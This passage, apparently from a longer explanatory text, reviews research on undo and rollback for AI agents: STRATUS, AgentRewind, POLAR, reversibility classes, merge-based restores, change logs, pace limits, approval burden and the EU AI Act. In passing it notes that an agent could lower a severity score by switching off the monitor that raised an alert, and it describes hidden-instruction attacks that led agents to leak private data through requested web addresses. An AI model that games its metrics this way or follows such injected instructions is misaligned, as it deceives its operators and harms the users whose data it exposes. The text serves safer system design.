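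The log matters because language models can lose track of what has already happened. In one test, the models had to get several friends to a wedding, and at 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also report that GPT-o1 found a workable schedule. They describe results for four planning problems but give no success rates, and the problems tested rescheduling rather than cancelling real bookings.

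*STRATUS* lets agents repair cloud systems without asking anyone, as long as the repairs don't make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how badly a system is doing with a severity score:

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each counts. With invented weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with four alerts, one broken guarantee and two unhealthy machines scores 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

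The agent notes the score, then runs up to 20 commands and adds each change to a stack. If the score at the end is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo program works down the stack, reversing the latest change first. Only one agent can change the system at a time. The software refuses any command it can't undo or replaces it with one it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues give these examples:

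| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Changes stay |
| Install an upgrade | 15 → 22 → 11 | Changes stay |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, severity returns to 15 |

The rule allows severity to rise temporarily, as it does in many good repairs. STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two sets of test problems.

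Chen and colleagues proved that severity never ends up above its starting level, provided that every undo is exact. They acknowledge that exact undo is hard in practice because some changes affect other systems. The severity score also covers only what somebody chose to measure, so an agent can lower it by switching off the monitor that raised an alert. And because changes that leave the score the same are kept, an agent that tries five useless repairs before finding the right one could leave all five in place, making the operators' diagrams slightly less accurate.

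Undo can also help an agent with its own work. At each decision, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the files in the agent's workspace and its *context*, the text that the language model works from. A stuck agent can pick an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the broken files. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before this mistake, kept its finished repairs and chose the right mode. An agent without the tool tried to recreate the broken files but couldn't match the originals. An agent that could only start over lost its repairs every time and failed after 26 restarts.

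On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without the tool and 87.8% with it. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already got stuck. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, while carrying on with a fresh prompt rescued 8%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test they had not designed, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. They then removed parts of the tool to see which ones mattered:

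| What the agent gets back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the earlier context | 65.9% |
| Nothing (it carries on from where it is) | 62.2% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, but not the earlier files | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the context (the last row) is much worse than having no undo at all. It removes the agent's record of changes that are still in the files, so the agent works from outdated knowledge. An operator would be in the same position if someone restored last month's diagram but left the servers as they are today.

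AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a request to another company's service. It also depends on tests to detect when the agent has failed. *ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate reviewer that regularly checks the agent's progress and decides whether going back is justified. In the method's notes, anything the agent saw on the abandoned path counts as history to check again, because rewinding may have made it false. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

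### Refusing what cannot be undone

Kang and colleagues designed POLAR to check each tool call before it runs and block those with no known inverse. People write down in advance how to reverse the effects of each tool. For each call, the software looks for a sequence of reversing steps and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a compensating step loses points for what it leaves behind, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if undoing a change to a booking takes one step that scores 0.95 and another that scores 0.70 because of a fee, POLAR blocks the change.

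POLAR helped weaker agents on airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B's average reward rose from 0.35 to 0.46. But the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Stronger agents may make fewer mistakes for POLAR to catch, while their customers still ask for actions that nobody can reverse. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method did about as well overall. It did better than having no safeguard in seven of 18 combinations of model and field, compared with eight for POLAR. The rewards measure completed tasks, not how much harm either method prevented.

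*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that better planning can't remove the limits on undoing an agent's actions. Once an agent has sent an email, no algorithm can unsend it. But an algorithm can limit how much is undone when a user changes an instruction halfway through a task. The paper's method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes the work from that point on, and keeps the rest. In simulated tasks, this worked as well as starting again and wasted less than a fourteenth as many steps. Zhai and colleagues conclude that any further savings must come from changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

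Few research systems offer undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The count of 27 covers very different abilities, from restoring an agent's memory to reversing a payment. Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many works can reverse effects in the outside world, where people most need rollback.

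The evidence for agent rollback and related practices also comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, according to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). *UndoBench* (2026) offers a better way to test them. It uses 36 workflows and 36 faults to measure an agent's ability to do a task separately from its ability to recover when something fails halfway.

### Reversibility classes

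Before relying on an undo button, an operator needs to know what it will restore. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a study published in November, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever has to restore it already has the authority to do so, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

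For instance, if an agent publishes the wrong prices, it may have a copy of the old price list and permission to restore it. But customers have already read the wrong prices, so the third condition is not met.

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest rules for them. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the last column shortens the rules.

| Class | Can the action be undone? | Example | Suggested rule |
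|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Reading a file | Go ahead |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Go ahead, then tell somebody |
| R2 | Not exactly, but a known action makes up for it at limited cost | Booking a room that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3 | Only with another person's help or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
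| R4 | No | Emailing private data to an outsider | Never act without authorization |

An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an unfamiliar tool counts as R4 until somebody classifies it. The classes don't measure harm, so an R2 action can still do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

The study includes a registry of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It puts 333 of them in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this classification, more than half of the tools that change anything can do something irreversible. The protocol has its own labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but none of them can express compensation. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into classes, the results differed from the registry's classes for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

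The registry is still a draft. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The check wasn't independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and gave 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The sample also deliberately included a large share of the harder classes, so the results don't measure the registry's overall accuracy.

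The disagreement over R1, the class for exactly restorable tools, is the most worrying. The sample contained all 31 tools listed as R1 in the registry, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. R1 is also the only class in which an agent may change something without approval. Some of the differences arose because definitions were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification to an outsider counts as disclosure. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi had derived the correct answers from those same rules, so the checks tested only whether the software followed them.

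A tool's name may not be enough to classify it. When an agent closed a browser tab containing unsaved text, reopening the tab restored the text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor.

### When undo erases a colleague's work

An exact undo can do damage if somebody else has worked on the system since. Suppose an agent mistakenly changes a refund deadline from 14 days to 41, and a colleague later updates the phone hours in the same file. There are three ways to undo the agent's mistake:

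- A *snapshot restore* puts the whole file back as it was before the agent's edit.
- A *conditional restore* does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since.
- A *three-way merge* compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. It reverses what the agent changed and keeps what others changed later.

| | Refund deadline | Phone hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's edit | 14 days | 9 to 5 |
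| After the agent's edit | 41 days | 9 to 5 |
| After the colleague's edit | 41 days | 8 to 6 |
| **Result of a snapshot restore** | 14 days | 9 to 5 |
| **Result of a conditional restore** | 41 days | 8 to 6 |
| **Result of a three-way merge** | 14 days | 8 to 6 |

Only the merge gives the right file. The snapshot erases the colleague's work, and the conditional restore leaves the mistake for a person to fix. Waghmare and Sufi found this pattern in all four files they tested. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge also stopped and left the file unchanged.

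A merge compares the text of the edits and doesn't check whether their meanings conflict. If the colleague had added an example in which a customer who books on 1 March can get a refund until 11 April, the merge would keep it. The file would then give a deadline of 14 days alongside an example that assumes 41 days.

Databases have the same problem. In another experiment, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both the table and the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. When a check for later changes was added, it blocked the undo and the row was kept.

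In Git, an undo command meant for the agent's commit instead removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place. The colleague's file survived on disk, and again a simple check prevented the error.

These experiments didn't test what happens when a colleague saves new work between the check and the restore. The check would then be out of date, as the slow Enactor's check was at AWS. To be safe, the software has to check and restore in a single step. A database can do this for one value with an instruction such as "set the deadline to 14 if it is still 41".

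An optimizer that keeps changing a system also shortens the time in which a simple undo works. In the model with 1,000 settings, each setting has a 98% chance of staying unchanged for a day. If an agent changes ten settings, the chance that all ten are still as the agent left them is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, after a day, 24% after a week and less than 1% after 30 days. By then a conditional restore will almost never run, and a snapshot restore will almost always erase a newer change.

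### What a change log should contain

The log needs to help people understand a change as well as reverse it. An entry for the move that misled the booking service's operator might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Bookings database moved from server 4 to server 9; spare copy moved from server 7 to server 2 |
| When | 3 March, 02:14 to 02:31 |
| Which process | Placement optimizer, version 5.2, under the standing approval of 1 February |
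| Reason | Server 4 cost more than the workload justified |
| Expected effect | Saves $40 a day; no request takes more than 0.2 seconds |
| How to reverse | Run the saved script; needs server 4 to be free, so check with the accounts department first |

Real logs often lack the last three fields. The US market's costly audit trail doesn't record why a program cancelled an order, and Azure's log didn't identify the queries that an index had slowed down.

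The expected effect of a change deserves more attention than it gets. Chang and Geng's system records an agent's reasoning and the alternatives it considered, which can be useful, but a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. A prediction is easier to check. If the predicted saving was $40 a day and the bill hasn't changed, somebody should review the move, whatever the logged reason.

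Instructions for reversing a change can also become outdated. The script in the example stops working once the accounts department starts using server 4. Software could test each set of instructions regularly and mark any that fail, so that the operator doesn't discover the problem during an outage.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a log can make undo easier to request. The paper's software saves a new version of an agent's memory each time the agent adds to it, with a short description of what changed. A user can then ask in ordinary language to return to the memory as it was before a certain fact was added, without knowing the version number. This restores only the agent's memory and doesn't undo anything the agent did because of it.

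### Who reads it at machine speed

When agents work as fast as those that ported Bun, no one can read every log entry as it arrives, so other programs will read most of them. The deployment tool that deleted a company's automatic indexes would have kept them if it had checked a log of Azure's changes. Software can also redraw diagrams from the log and compare each change's expected effect with what happened.

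During an incident, the operator also needs the log to find out what has changed on server 7 since she last looked, so she should be able to search it by component as well as by time. At a regular review, she wants the net result. If the optimizer has moved the database from server 4 to 9, back to 4 and then to 9 again, she needs a single line showing the move from 4 to 9.

A net summary shortens the log more when changes fall repeatedly on the same settings. At 20 random changes a day in the model with 1,000 settings, a month's log has 600 entries and covers about 455 different settings, so the summary is only about a quarter shorter than the log. If all the changes fall on the same 100 settings, the summary has at most 100 lines.

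### Limits on the pace of change

When even the summary is too long, the remaining option is to make fewer changes. A cap on changes that the responsible people haven't yet reviewed might work better than a fixed daily cap, which is simple but doesn't depend on whether anyone is keeping up. With 1,000 settings and a limit of 50 unreviewed changes, staff who started with full knowledge would always be right about at least 95% of the settings. The optimizer could make ten new changes a day if they reviewed ten a day, and it would stop at 50 unreviewed changes if they stopped reviewing.

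Such a limit delays improvements. The delay does the least harm when the optimizer makes its most valuable changes first, and the most when conditions shift quickly, as they do at traffic signals. Urgent repairs would need an exemption and should be marked in the log for review afterwards.

A cap on the number of changes also encourages large changes that count as one. Bun's port was a single pull request with a million new lines. A cap should therefore count the components affected. STRATUS's limit of 20 commands has a similar weakness, since one command can restart one server or all of them. The limit is meant to bound the size of each repair, and STRATUS doesn't limit how many repairs an agent makes in a day.

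### The burden of approvals

Asking a person before each risky action also limits the pace, but it takes up attention they need for everything else. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how much by replaying recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counting how often different rules would have required approval. Some runs contained attacks, which were hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. In 29 of the successful attacks, they could identify the action responsible.

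| When the rule asks for approval | Approvals in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions with severe effects | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to reversibility class and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the second and required only nine more approvals. It caught all 11 because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. (An agent can leak data by putting it in the address it requests.) When the rule treated opening a page as ordinary reading, it caught 18 harmful actions, the same number as asking before every change.

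The classes therefore did not reduce the number of approvals. Runs averaged 1.6 approvals each, and 85% of the successful ordinary runs would have stopped for approval at least once. A team that gives its agents 200 such tasks a day would have to answer about 315 requests. At 30 seconds each, which is not long to judge an action properly, that would take more than two and a half hours. Saving a copy before editing a file, so that the edit could count as R1, removed only one approval from the ordinary runs.

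The replay also couldn't test whether people would have given the right answers. Bainbridge's doubts about having people check a computer's decisions apply here too, and a person who approves 300 requests a day has a strong incentive to stop reading them. Before someone approves an action, POLAR can at least show the steps that would reverse it. But one of its optional modes treats a word such as "yes" in the user's recent messages as consent, so a "yes" to a different question could count as approval.

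People can approve a range of actions instead of each one. An agent that handles complaints might be allowed to refund up to $500 a day without asking, which is the kind of budget Waghmare and Sufi suggest for R2. Kelowna's engineers similarly set limits in advance for the city's adaptive signals. Approving a range takes far less attention, and the people responsible can still predict the worst that the software will do within its limits.

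### The EU's rules on logs and planned changes

The EU's AI Act similarly applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used to manage road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Those rules would not normally cover software that only chooses database indexes or which shelf to put sun cream on.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases, far longer than Azure keeps its tuning history by default. But Article 12 doesn't generally require an entry to give the reason for a change, its expected effect or a way to reverse it, so a company could comply with a log that an operator would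 find hard to use.

A high-risk AI system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one. For example, the maker of a traffic controller might specify that the software will adjust its weights every month and that average delay will stay within a stated range.

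This exception gives engineers and regulators a description of how the controller may change, but not of how it is affecting the streets. Retiming signals is the controller's ordinary work, so neither article requires anyone to announce or approve a new timing.

Under the original Act, these rules would apply to the high-risk uses it lists from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The dates could change again, so companies planning around them should check the current text of the Act.
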